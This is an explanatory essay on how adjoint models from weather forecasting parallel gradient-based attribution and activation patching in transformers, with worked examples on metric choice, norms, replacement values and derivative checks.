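# What adjoint sensitivity methods teach about gradient-based attribution in neural networks

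## The calculation that weather adjoints and network gradients share

Gradient-based attribution methods estimate how much each part of a neural network contributed to a particular output. They rely on derivatives, the rates at which the output would change if each number inside the network changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all of them. Researchers use these estimates to choose which few parts of a language model to study more closely. Meteorologists have made the same calculation since the 1980s, using programs called adjoint models. They use it to trace a feature of a forecast, such as the strength of a storm, back to the temperatures, winds and observations from which the forecast started.

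In both fields, the direct way to find out whether one part of a large computation drove the result is to alter that part, run everything again and compare. Each run tests only one part, so testing them all takes too much computation. A weather model would need one extra run for every number in its starting state, which Barkmeijer, in *Adjoint diagnostics for the atmosphere and ocean*, put at around 100 million for the operational models of 2009. Language models have the same problem. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla when it processes a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).

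### A forecast as a chain of steps

Errico (1997), in *What Is an Adjoint Model?*, explained the method to fellow meteorologists with nothing beyond first-year calculus and some linear algebra, and his account applies to neural networks almost unchanged. A forecast model takes in a long list of numbers, a, and turns it into another long list, b. One entry of a might be the temperature at a particular grid point and height when the forecast begins; an entry of b might be the temperature at the same place a day later. The model gets from a to b in many small steps, so that

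b = B_N(… B₂(B₁(a)) …)

where each B is a time step, or a smaller piece of one such as the routine that computes rainfall.

Instead of trying to explain all of b at once, the analyst picks a single number that depends on b, such as the central pressure of a cyclone or the mean squared error of the temperature forecast. This number is called the measure J. The unaltered forecast is called the control run, and the analyst asks what would have made J different from its value in that run.

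Before adjoints, meteorologists changed the model's starting values by a chosen amount, called a perturbation, and ran it again to find the impact, the actual change in J. Each run produces a whole new forecast, so it can be used to find the impact on any number of measures, but only for one perturbation. Errico warned that another perturbation of the same size in the same general area might change J quite differently. A single run can therefore show how one change affected J, but not that J is more sensitive to the wind in one place than in another.

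The adjoint method works with the model's derivative instead. If a′ is a small change in the input, the first step turns it into a change of approximately M₁a′. Here M₁ is the step's Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives of each of its outputs with respect to each of its inputs, at the values through which the control run actually passed. The second step turns M₁a′ into M₂M₁a′, and so on to the end. This forward chain of multiplications is the tangent linear model. Let g be the gradient of J with respect to the output b. Then the predicted change in the measure is

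J′ = gᵀ M_N … M₂ M₁ a′

where the superscript T marks a transpose, the interchange of rows and columns.

Everything now depends on the order of multiplication. Working from the right, one begins with a particular perturbation and carries it forward. At the end one knows the approximate change in every output, and hence in every J, but a new perturbation means starting again. Working from the left, one begins with g and carries it backward. The product gᵀM_N … M₁ is a list with one entry per input, and it is complete before any perturbation has entered the calculation. As a column it reads

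∂J/∂a = M₁ᵀ M₂ᵀ … M_Nᵀ g

and this is the adjoint model: the same Jacobians, transposed, in reverse order. Each entry is the sensitivity of J to one input. To estimate the impact of any perturbation, one multiplies each input's change by its sensitivity and adds up the products. No further run is necessary, however many perturbations one cares to try.

Errico explains in the lecture slides *Adjoint Models as Analytical Tools* that a perturbed run gives the exact responses of all measures to one perturbation, while an adjoint run gives linearized estimates of one measure's response to all perturbations. Because both orders of multiplication yield the same J′, the adjoint estimate is exactly as accurate as the tangent linear one. Running the adjoint backward in time propagates the gradient backward, not the weather.

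The saving is large because each step requires only a matrix-vector product, so the Jacobians never have to be written out in full. Talagrand (2018), in *A few reminiscences about the genesis of 4D-Var, and what followed*, writes that the adjoint calculation takes at most four times as many operations as the direct one, and about twice as many in practice. These figures assume that the computer keeps everything from the control run in memory. The adjoint calculation needs this information because each step's Jacobian depends on the state at that step.

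### Two steps worked by hand

Take a model with two inputs and two steps. Step 1 computes u₁ = a₁a₂ and u₂ = a₁ + a₂. Step 2 computes b₁ = u₁ + 3u₂ and b₂ = u₂². The measure is J = b₁ − b₂. Starting from a = (2, 1), the control run passes through u = (2, 3), ends at b = (11, 9) and gives J = 2. The Jacobians at those values are

```
M₁ = | 1  2 |        M₂ = | 1  3 |
     | 1  1 |             | 0  6 |
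```

and g = (1, −1), because J rises with b₁ and falls with b₂.

The backward pass first computes M₂ᵀg = (1, −3), then M₁ᵀ(1, −3) = (−2, −1). So J falls at a rate of 2 as a₁ rises and at a rate of 1 as a₂ rises. The single pass gives both of these rates, as well as the sensitivities of J to the intermediate values u₁ and u₂, which are 1 and −3. Meteorologists studying starting conditions seldom have much use for these intermediate sensitivities, but they are the main thing that people who study the inside of neural networks want from the calculation.

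In the forward calculation, a perturbation of 0.1 in a₁ becomes (0.1, 0.1) after M₁ and (0.4, 0.6) after M₂. The predicted change in J is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which matches the adjoint's −2 × 0.1. The pair (0.4, 0.6) can also be used to predict the change in any other measure, but it contains no information about the effect of a₂.

We can check the estimate by rerunning the two steps. With a₁ = 2.1, they give J = 1.79, a change of −0.21. With a₁ = 3, the estimated change is −2 and the actual change is −3. The gradient is exact in both cases, but the larger perturbation is outside the linear regime, the range over which the straight-line estimate is accurate enough for the purpose.

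### What meteorologists use it for

Errico's own example has the same structure but far more inputs. He studied a cyclone that deepened explosively over the 24 hours from 14 February 1982. He defined J as the average vorticity (the local rate of spin) at the end of the forecast, in a box around the cyclone that spanned the lower half of the atmosphere. One adjoint run gave the sensitivity of J to wind, temperature and humidity at every grid point. At the most sensitive locations, a change of 1 K in temperature altered J about nine times as much as a change of 1 m/s in the northward wind. J was most sensitive to changes at a pressure of about 650 hPa, well above the ground, whereas one would expect from simple arguments about cyclone growth that the sensitivity would peak at the surface or at the top of the weather-bearing layer. Errico also checked his gradient against full nonlinear runs.

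Most of the attention to adjoints, however, has come from a different problem, data assimilation, which estimates the starting state for a forecast. Because nobody can measure the atmosphere everywhere, forecasters take a short earlier forecast valid for the same time, called the background, and adjust it toward the observations. The adjusted state is called the analysis. The difference between an observation and the background's prediction of it is called the innovation. If the background temperature at a weather station is 12 °C and the thermometer shows 14 °C, the innovation is 2 °C, and the analysis will usually fall between the two, nearer to the value with the smaller expected error.

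The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) does this with four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var). ECMWF's *20 years of 4D-Var* explains that the system looks for the starting state that best reconciles the background with all the observations made over a 12-hour window. The misfit is a J with an enormous number of inputs, and the search involves computing its gradient repeatedly.

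Talagrand's recollections show how slowly adjoint data assimilation developed. Around 1979–80 G. R. Kontarev, a visitor from G. I. Marchuk's group in the Soviet Union, gave a seminar on adjoint equations at ECMWF. Talagrand, who was on the staff there, wanted a way to carry information from later observations back to an earlier state. He later learned that two Soviet researchers had already published an adjoint assimilation in 1976, for an exactly linear case. D. G. Cacuci proposed adjoints for sensitivity studies in 1981. In 1986 R. N. Hoffman reported a variational assimilation that computed its gradients directly, by finite differences. It worked but required too much computation to be practical. J. M. Lewis and J. C. Derber published an adjoint version in 1985, as did F.-X. Le Dimet and Talagrand in 1986. Philippe Courtier then showed that the method could handle real observations in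 a realistic model. ECMWF put 4D-Var into daily operation on 25 November 1997.

Once the adjoint code existed, people used it for other purposes. Errico mentions tuning uncertain model parameters and deciding where to send aircraft for extra measurements. Barkmeijer describes an oceanographic study that traced water welling up off California to where it had been a year earlier. In its fifty-year history of the subject, ECMWF adds observation impact, an adjoint-based estimate of how much each observation reduced or increased the forecast error. The more laborious alternative is an observing system experiment, in which a weather centre withholds one class of observations, reruns the forecasting system over a long period and compares the forecasts. Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, note that many centres maintain the adjoint diagnostic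 to complement such experiments.

### Transformers and activation patching

The networks in question here are mostly transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer receives a text as a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, for how likely it is to come next. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write one layer of the computation as

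h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + attention output + MLP output

The quantity h is the residual stream, a list of numbers for each position in the text. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. The attention output is the sum of several attention heads' outputs. These heads move information between positions. Each head computes a query, a key and a value at every position. The better the query at one position matches the key at a second, the more of the second position's value the head copies to the first. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, uses simple units called neurons to transform each position separately.

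Each layer of a transformer updates the residual stream as a weather model updates its state at each time step, by adding a change to the old state. The final residual stream is therefore the initial encoding of the text plus every component's contribution. A change in an early head can affect the output directly, through this sum, and indirectly, by altering the input to later components. Backpropagation, the chain-rule procedure used to train networks, adds both kinds of effect together in one gradient. Training uses derivatives with respect to the network's weights, whereas attribution holds the weights fixed and uses derivatives with respect to the activations, the numbers that the components produce on a given input.

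Activation patching is the network equivalent of a perturbed forecast. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda illustrates it with the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". The second prompt differs only in that Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". Much of what the network computes, such as that the text is English or that a name should follow, therefore stays roughly the same. The measure J is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", which depends on the choice between the names and largely cancels everything else.

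Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the procedure step by step:

1. Run the network on one prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the other prompt, but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved value and let the later layers recompute.
3. See how far J has moved, then repeat for every component of interest.

Other names for this include causal tracing and interchange intervention. Patching changes only what differs between the two prompts, whereas plain ablation sets an activation to zero or to an average, so ablating a head removes everything it was contributing. Patching can go in either direction, and the two directions can give different results. Here, the unaltered run is the clean run, and the replacement values come from the other prompt.

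### Attribution patching

Patching every component in turn has the drawback that drove meteorologists to adjoints, and Nanda proposed the same remedy, in a project that began at Anthropic. If the two prompts differ in only one detail, the change in any single activation ought to be fairly small. One can then treat the patch as a small perturbation and estimate its impact from the gradient:

impact ≈ (patched activation − clean activation) · ∂J/∂activation

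The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The derivative comes from the clean run, as in Kramár and colleagues' version. Nanda wrote the formula for patching in the opposite direction, with the derivative at the corrupted prompt. This method, called attribution patching, uses two forward passes to get the activations and one backward pass to get the gradient for all components together.

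In the two-step example, let u₁ and u₂ be the components, and take the replacement values from a second run that starts at a = (2, 2) and passes through u = (4, 4). Patching u₁ from 2 to 4 has an estimated impact of 2 × 1 = 2, and recomputing step 2 gives exactly the same value. Patching u₂ from 3 to 4 has an estimated impact of 1 × (−3) = −3, but the actual change in J is −4. The estimate is wrong because the model squares u₂ and a linear estimate ignores the resulting curvature. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) attributes errors in real networks to the same cause, curvature over a finite patch.

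Nanda compared the compute the two methods need on GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers and about 1,200 attention heads. Activation patching of each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes about 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which is equivalent to about four forward passes because a backward pass needs roughly twice as much compute as a forward one. The difference is 30,000-fold. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible person would patch whole heads first and split only the important ones by position. The two methods still scale differently. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports that, with n prompts and k components, activation patching takes on the order of nk forward passes, while attribution patching takes on the order of n forward and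 backward passes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses the same two forward passes and one backward pass to score all the connections between components, which far outnumber the components themselves.

Linear estimates are also convenient because they can be added. In Errico's storm, the estimated effect of a warmer spot and a stronger wind together is the sum of their separate estimated effects. In a transformer, the estimate for a whole attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads. Nanda points out that estimates for heads in different layers can't be added this way. The difference in an earlier head's activation causes part of the difference in a later head's, so adding the two estimates would count that part twice.

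Nanda offered the method as an exploratory tool for finding candidates to be tested by actual patching. Kramár and colleagues likewise patch components in order of estimated effect, which weeds out false alarms with little computation. A component that matters but has an estimate near zero is a worse problem, because it may rank too low for anyone to test it.

### Where the two fields match and where they differ

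| In weather forecasting | In a neural network |
|---|---|
| Time steps and physics routines | Layers |
| Winds, temperatures and humidity on a grid | Activations |
| Control run | Clean run |
| J: a storm's average vorticity | J: the difference between two logits |
| Tangent linear model | Forward-mode differentiation |
| Adjoint model | Backpropagation |
| Nonlinear run with a perturbation | Activation patching |
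| Observation impact | Attribution patching |
| Observing system experiment | Ablation |

The entries for derivatives name the same operations in both fields. Laloyaux and colleagues, who work with a neural network that forecasts the weather directly from observations, call its Jacobian-vector product equivalent to the tangent linear model and its vector-Jacobian product equivalent to the adjoint. In *Implementation of tangent linear and adjoint models for neural networks*, Xiao, Jing and colleagues (2026) built such an adjoint into the China Meteorological Administration's global forecast model. They take the dot product of the network's output y with a fixed vector y* and use standard machine-learning software to differentiate it with respect to the input. The result is Jᵀy*, where J here stands for the Jacobian. This is an adjoint step, and computing it requires no knowledge of the network's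 internal structure.

Observation impact and attribution patching also correspond closely. Both multiply a specific change by a gradient. The change is analysis minus background for observation impact, and patched minus clean activation for attribution patching. The correspondence in the last row is looser, because withholding satellite data for weeks affects each new background as well as each analysis, while an ablation in a single forward pass has no such accumulating effect.

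Some differences favour the network. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, while a forecast can run for any number of steps, with small perturbations growing until no linear estimate describes them. Network derivatives are also easier to obtain and more complete. Weather centres have traditionally written adjoint code by going through the forecast model line by line. For a line such as Z = Y × X, the programmer writes one adjoint line that passes the sensitivity of Z back to X with a factor of Y, and another that passes it back to Y with a factor of X. The adjoint lines are placed in the reverse of the model's order. This can be hard for physics such as clouds and convection, and ECMWF's early adjoint either ignored those processes or greatly simplified them. Network software computes derivatives automatically and without such omissions. Some researchers now want the same for weather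 models. *4D-Var using Hessian approximation and backpropagation* (2024) runs a small-scale 4D-Var with automatic gradients and no separately written adjoint.

An exact derivative describes the effects of infinitesimal changes, which may differ from the effects of large ones. Errico's slides warn that an adjoint can therefore be "formally correct but useless" when the changes of interest are large. Network researchers have less excuse than meteorologists for not checking this, because testing a candidate takes one more forward pass, while an observing system experiment requires repeated assimilation and forecasting over a long period.

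Weather sensitivities are easier to interpret than network gradients because they have physical units. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) observe in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that a forecast's outputs are physical quantities, so the size and direction of a response mean something on their own. Errico could say that 1 K mattered more than 1 m/s, and a reader can judge whether those are comparable errors for a thermometer and a wind gauge. A gradient with respect to one entry of the residual stream can't be judged this way. Even the choice of entries is arbitrary because, as Barez and colleagues note, no operation in the stream singles out its individual axes. Attribution patching partly avoids this problem by multiplying the gradient by an actual difference between two runs. The result is in the units of J and does not depend on the choice of axes, but it does depend on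 the second prompt, which the researcher has to choose.

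## Choosing what to measure and what change to ask about

An adjoint run gives the sensitivities of one measure, J. Errico stresses that his map for the 1982 storm applies only to the mean vorticity in his box. It does not show how the same changes in temperature or wind would affect the storm's central pressure, even though pressure and vorticity are related. The size of the change also matters. Baker and Langland (2007), in *Diagnostics for Evaluating the Impact of Satellite Observations*, note that an observation with a large sensitivity has almost no effect on the forecast if its innovation (its difference from the model's prior estimate) is zero. The analyst therefore has to choose both a measure and a change, and either choice can reorder the results.

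### The measure

The only formal requirement is that J be differentiable at the control run. The average vorticity in a box meets it because it is a linear function of the winds. Squared forecast error, a more common choice, also meets it. If J is the average of (T_forecast − T_verifying)² over an area, its derivative with respect to the forecast temperature at one point is 2(T_forecast − T_verifying) times that point's share of the area. The backward pass therefore starts from the places where the forecast was wrong. Baker and Langland describe a version that weights errors in different variables by energy and combines them into a single number in joules per kilogram. Because squared error is quadratic, estimating the improvement from the gradient gives twice the true value for a change that removes the error entirely.

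Some features of a forecast have no useful derivative. To locate a cyclone's centre, a program compares the pressures at neighbouring grid points and picks the lowest. If the pressures change slightly, the located centre stays at the same grid point until it jumps to another. Errico suggests looking for a differentiable algorithm that gives an equivalent result, but expects that none exists for some features. The token that a language model ranks first also changes in jumps, so researchers instead differentiate the scores used to rank the tokens.

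They can do so in several ways, and a two-outcome output is enough to show how the choices differ. Let p be the probability of the first outcome and d its logit minus the other's, so that p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). The derivative of log p with respect to d is 1 − p, and that of p is p(1 − p). Suppose that a patch moves the output from 0.9/0.1 to 0.6/0.4, which lowers d from 2.20 to 0.41, and that the gradient predicts this fall in d exactly, so that any remaining error comes from the choice of J. The last row is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

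| Measure J | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −1.79 | −1.79 |
| Log-probability of the first outcome | −0.18 | −0.41 |
| Probability of the first outcome | −0.16 | −0.30 |
| KL divergence from the clean output | 0 | 0.23 |

On a single two-outcome prompt, the first three measures rank all components identically because their gradients are multiples of one another. The rankings can differ after averaging over prompts, because log-probability gives little weight to prompts on which the model is already confident of the first outcome, while the logit difference does not reduce their weight. With a full vocabulary, the rankings can differ even on one prompt, because the probability of "Mary" depends on every other token's logit.

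Nanda recommends measuring the logit difference when the model chooses between two answers, and the correct token's logit or log-probability otherwise. Probability can make a large effect look small. For example, a patch that raises the correct token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 moves it halfway to certainty in log-probability, but only about 1% of the way in probability. A single logit's value means nothing on its own, because adding 1 to every logit leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

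The logit difference has problems too. It increases whether the right answer's logit rises or the wrong one's falls. Nanda's example uses one prompt about the Eiffel Tower and another about the Colosseum, with J as the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Patching from the first prompt into the second can raise J merely by destroying information about the Colosseum, without supplying any about Paris. The logit difference is also unbounded. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, point out that a circuit (a subset of components supposed to carry out a task) can score far above 100% of the full model's logit difference. In an average over circuits of different sizes, these high scores can hide shortfalls at other sizes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers the KL divergence for a similar reason: a search that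 maximises a task score can end with a circuit that performs the task more strongly than the original model.

### Why the KL divergence has no gradient at the clean run

The KL divergence compares the whole clean distribution p with the altered distribution q:

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. For the patch in the table,

D = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 ≈ 0.23 nats,

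where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. To get the linear estimate, write q for the altered probability of the first outcome. The derivative of D is then −0.9/q + 0.1/(1 − q). At the clean run q = 0.9, which gives −1 + 1 = 0.

The backward pass thus starts from g = 0, and multiplying by Jacobians keeps it at zero, so every component receives an attribution of exactly 0, including those whose removal would severely damage the output. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* explains that this happens because the divergence is at its minimum on the clean run, and uses task-specific measures instead. A meteorologist who defined J as the squared difference from the control forecast would have the same problem. Squared forecast error usually avoids it because it compares the forecast with a separate verifying analysis.

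*Beyond Patching* (2026) nevertheless argues for KL as the attribution measure, because researchers usually go on to judge circuits by their KL divergence from the clean output. Using the same measure for both is reasonable, but it doesn't work with an ordinary gradient at the clean run. Researchers have to take the gradient somewhere else, such as at the corrupted prompt, or use second derivatives.

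### Units and the smallest sufficient change

Even with J fixed, its sensitivities to different inputs have different units. In Errico's storm they were vorticity per kelvin, vorticity per metre per second and vorticity per unit of humidity. Where each sensitivity was greatest, a change of 1 K had about the same effect as a change of 0.6 grams of water vapour per kilogram of air. A change of 1 K had nine times the effect of a change of 1 m/s, but this makes temperature more important than wind only if 1 K and 1 m/s are changes of comparable size.

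Errico makes this precise by asking for the smallest change in the starting state that would produce a desired ΔJ. This is useful when a forecast has missed, because it shows whether a reasonable correction to the starting state could have fixed it. Let gₖ be the sensitivity to input k. To define "smallest" we need a norm, a rule for adding up changes of different kinds. His is

I = ½ Σ wₖ(Δaₖ)²

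where the weights wₖ express how much a unit change in each input counts. The task is to minimise I subject to Σ gₖΔaₖ = ΔJ. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, setting the derivative with respect to each Δaₖ to zero gives wₖΔaₖ = λgₖ, and hence

Δaₖ = λgₖ/wₖ, with λ = ΔJ / Σ(gₖ²/wₖ).

The optimal perturbation is the gradient divided by the norm's weights. One adjoint run is enough to find it, as long as the change stays within the linear regime. (Asking instead which perturbation will itself grow the most leads to singular vectors, which the next section takes up.)

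Suppose there are just two inputs, temperature and wind, with sensitivities of 9 per kelvin and 1 per metre per second, and the desired ΔJ is 1. If 1 K counts the same as 1 m/s, both weights are 1. The smallest change is then 0.11 K and 0.012 m/s, and temperature supplies 99% of the effect. If 1 K counts the same as 10 m/s, the model, the forecast and the gradient stay the same, but the weight on temperature becomes 100. The smallest change is then 0.05 K and 0.55 m/s, and wind supplies 55% of the effect.

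A norm that counts only the largest single change gives a third answer, which is to move every input by the same amount in its helpful direction, here 0.1 K and 0.1 m/s. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) used a norm of this kind to find the smallest change to a film that would reverse the direction of motion in the output of flyvis, a neural network built from the wiring of the fruit fly's visual system. The pixel changes needed were about a fifth to a quarter of the film's contrast. This was too large for a single gradient, so the search recomputed the gradient up to 60 times. Random noise of the same maximum size reversed the direction in none of 660 trials on flyvis and the comparison networks.

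### What counts as small inside a network

Activations have no physical units from which to set the norm's weights, and even their scale is arbitrary. A ReLU neuron passes positive inputs through and turns negative ones into zero. If we multiply its incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function, but the neuron's activation is ten times larger and J is a tenth as sensitive to it. A plain sum of squares is hard to defend as a norm because the neuron's share of the optimal effect then falls a hundredfold relative to the others, even though the function hasn't changed.

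One fix is to measure each activation in units of its usual variation across prompts, so that wₖ = 1/σₖ², where σₖ is the activation's standard deviation. The numbers in an attention head's output vary together, so they require a full covariance matrix C rather than separate variances. The formula then becomes Δa = λCg, and the result no longer depends on the choice of axes. This scaling is probably the closest counterpart to weighting by likely errors in the starting state. It works badly for learned features, the directions in activation space that researchers find by training a second model, because these are usually inactive. A feature that is 5 on one prompt in 10,000 and zero otherwise has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so its ordinary active value would count as a change of 100 standard deviations.

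Another option is to compare components by the norm of what each adds to the residual stream. LayerNorm rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer's computation, so, as Nanda notes, whether a contribution is small depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream. Heads, neurons and features in the stream can all be expressed as vectors there, so the norm puts them on one scale, and the neuron rescaling above doesn't change it. But the norm doesn't distinguish changes that affect later layers from changes that don't.

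A norm can also be based on the output. Near the clean run, the KL divergence grows with the square of the perturbation, and the matrix that describes this growth is the Fisher information. The divergence can define a norm even though its gradient at the clean run is zero, which makes it useless as J for a first-order estimate there. With this norm, the formula finds the change that moves J while disturbing the model's predictions as little as possible. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for heads that compensate when others are ablated and uses a Fisher geometry in ranking them.

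None of these seems right for every purpose. The size of the change in the stream looks easiest to defend for comparing different kinds of component, while usual variation makes more sense for comparing heads. Even then, the choice of units affects how simple the explanation looks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) finds that circuits made of MLP neurons can be considerably smaller than equally good circuits in the other representations tested.

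### How large a change, and in which direction

Meteorologists are usually interested in perturbations about as large as the uncertainty in the starting state. Errico applies this to deciding where to send aircraft for extra measurements. The choice depends on both the sensitivity at a location and the likely error in the analysis there, so high sensitivity does not justify a flight where the analysis is already accurate.

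The pattern of the change matters as well as its size. Errico changed the humidity in a 2,000 km square by 1 gram per kilogram, adding moisture where the sensitivity was positive and removing it where it was negative. He stopped at zero wherever removing the full amount would have made the humidity negative. When he instead added the same amount everywhere, the effect on J was one-seventh as large, because the effects from regions of opposite sensitivity partly cancelled.

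The comparison with networks is weaker here. A forecast's starting state is an estimate of the real atmosphere, so researchers can study the likely size of its error. An activation in a forward pass has no such error because it is exactly what the network computed, so the researcher has to choose an alternative value to compare it with.

Attribution patching makes that choice through the replacement value r, since the estimate is (r − a)·g for an activation a. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists the main options:

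- zero, which is simple, though there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the network;
- the mean activation over some set of prompts;
- the activation from a paired counterfactual prompt, often called resample ablation;
- a constant chosen to minimise the model's loss;
- the value that results from adding random noise to the input.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the difference between zero ablation and mean ablation by splitting a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Suppose two heads each output a single number, and J has a sensitivity of 2 to each. Head A averages 5 across prompts, with values of 5.2 on the clean prompt and 4.6 on the counterfactual. Head B averages 0, with values of 1 and −1.

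| Replacement | Estimated impact of A | Estimated impact of B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −10.4 | −2 |
| Mean | −0.4 | −2 |
| Counterfactual | −1.2 | −4 |

Head A looks five times as important as B under zero replacement, and much less important under the other two replacements. Later layers may well depend on A's steady output of about 5, but that output has little to do with what distinguishes this prompt from others.

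### How much the replacement changes the result

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives a clear example of this in a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program, so the correct circuit was also known. One connection carried only token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing its values with those from another prompt therefore changes nothing, but replacing them with zeros destroys information the program needs. Earlier work had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit while testing three search algorithms that used or approximated replacement from other prompts, and all three appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues also used replacement from other prompts to define the correct circuit, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

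Miller and colleagues also re-examined the best-known circuit in GPT-2, which completes sentences like the one about John, Mary and the bag. The original study had reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Scores went above 100% or below 0% under other reasonable settings, which varied the replacement value, whether the ablation covered whole components or single connections, and whether it covered all token positions or only some. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that predicts a name will come next, while mean ablation suits one who takes that prediction as given.

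More recently, Dhawan measured this effect for gradient estimates by altering each of the 604 connection types in the fly network separately, in ten trained versions and for two behaviours, and comparing the real effects with attribution-patching scores. For mean replacement, scores calculated for the same replacement had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the real effects, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation. Scores calculated for zero replacement had a correlation of only 0.126. The mismatch affected the search for the most important connections less. The mismatched scores placed about 10 of the true top 20 in their own top 20, compared with 13 for the matched scores. The true top 20 also depended on the replacement, and only about six connections were in it under all three of zero, mean and counterfactual replacement. These figures come from a small vision network and may not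 apply to language models, but few studies have compared estimates with every single-component intervention.

Replacing a connection's signal with its mean can also mislead. When Dhawan averaged the signal over the same film used as the network's input, the mean still contained information about the motion. A search then found very small circuits that seemed to reproduce the behaviour in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. Only three of those circuits contained any path from the light receptors to the part that reads out the motion. In the other thirteen, the information about the motion came from the supposedly neutral replacement values. Dhawan's main results therefore use means from films of motion in other directions.

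How much of the input is ablated can matter as much as the value that replaces it. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) tested whether networks that assess heart function from ultrasound use the image of the ventricle. Ablating the ventricle throughout the clip led to the opposite conclusion from ablating it in two annotated frames. Filling the region with zeros also created a black patch, and the networks could respond to the patch itself.

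The choice of replacement value does not always matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating the heads responsible reduced accuracy on that task to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to each prompt. The agreement between the three results is much better evidence than any one of them alone. The choice did matter in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which tested image-network circuits against a continuous range of replacement values. Circuits found with zeros or means had low robustness, while a slower method that verifies the whole range found circuits of comparable size with 100% robustness.

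Counterfactual prompts keep the change close to inputs the network might encounter, but the result then depends on the particular pair of prompts. In Nanda's GPT-2 example, a fixed bias towards "John" accounted for about 1 of the total logit difference of 3. Also running the pair with the roles reversed cancels this bias. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that even exact patching effects vary widely between inputs for the same task. They therefore treat a component's importance as a random quantity that depends on both prompts, and recommend repeating the analysis on resampled data. For text with no natural counterpart, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses a zero baseline instead.

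Trying several replacements with attribution patching takes little extra computation because they all use the same gradient. The only additional forward passes collect the means or counterfactual activations. A component that ranks highly under only one replacement may still be important, but anyone who claims so should name that replacement.

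## Testing the linear estimate against full nonlinear runs

A gradient estimate can be wrong because the derivative contains a mistake, or because the derivative is right but the perturbation is too large for a linear estimate to be accurate. Meteorologists test for these separately because debugging fixes only the first problem, while the second requires a smaller perturbation or a better method.

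### Checking the derivative

The usual check on a tangent linear model is to shrink a perturbation and see whether the linear and nonlinear models come to agree. Chrust, in *Tangent linear and adjoint models for variational data assimilation*, an ECMWF lecture, writes the comparison as a ratio:

[M(x + λδx) − M(x)] / M′(λδx)

Here M is the full model, M′ is its tangent linear model, x is the control state, and δx is a perturbation of fixed shape, scaled by λ. As λ shrinks towards zero, the ratio should approach 1.

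In the two-step model worked by hand earlier, raising a₁ by λ changes J by −2λ − λ², while the linear prediction is −2λ. The ratio of the actual change to the predicted one is 1 + λ/2, which is 1.5 for λ = 1, 1.05 for λ = 0.1 and 1.005 for λ = 0.01. The ratio's distance from 1 should shrink in proportion to λ, as it does here. If the ratio settles at another value as λ shrinks, such as 0.9, the linear model either contains a bug or leaves something out.

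λ can't be made arbitrarily small on a computer, because subtracting two nearly equal numbers leaves mostly rounding error. This is a practical problem for language models, which often run in 16-bit arithmetic. In the common bfloat16 format, numbers between 2 and 4 are about 0.016 apart, so a change of 0.005 in a J near 2 may be lost. The check therefore needs 32-bit arithmetic or better. Rounding can also affect measurements of full-size patches. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* reports that its method reduced errors on the model Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, but by only 10% to 23% when the final readout was recomputed in 64-bit arithmetic.

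The adjoint has its own check. For any two vectors x and y,

⟨M′x, y⟩ = ⟨x, M\*y⟩

where M\* is the adjoint and the angle brackets denote the dot product. Take x = (3, −1) and y = (2, 5) in the two-step model. The tangent linear model carries x forward to (7, 12), whose product with y is 14 + 60 = 74. The adjoint carries y back to (38, 40), whose product with x is 114 − 40 = 74. Both sides are linear, so the vectors don't have to be small and the two numbers should agree to rounding error. In Chrust's example they share their first 15 digits.

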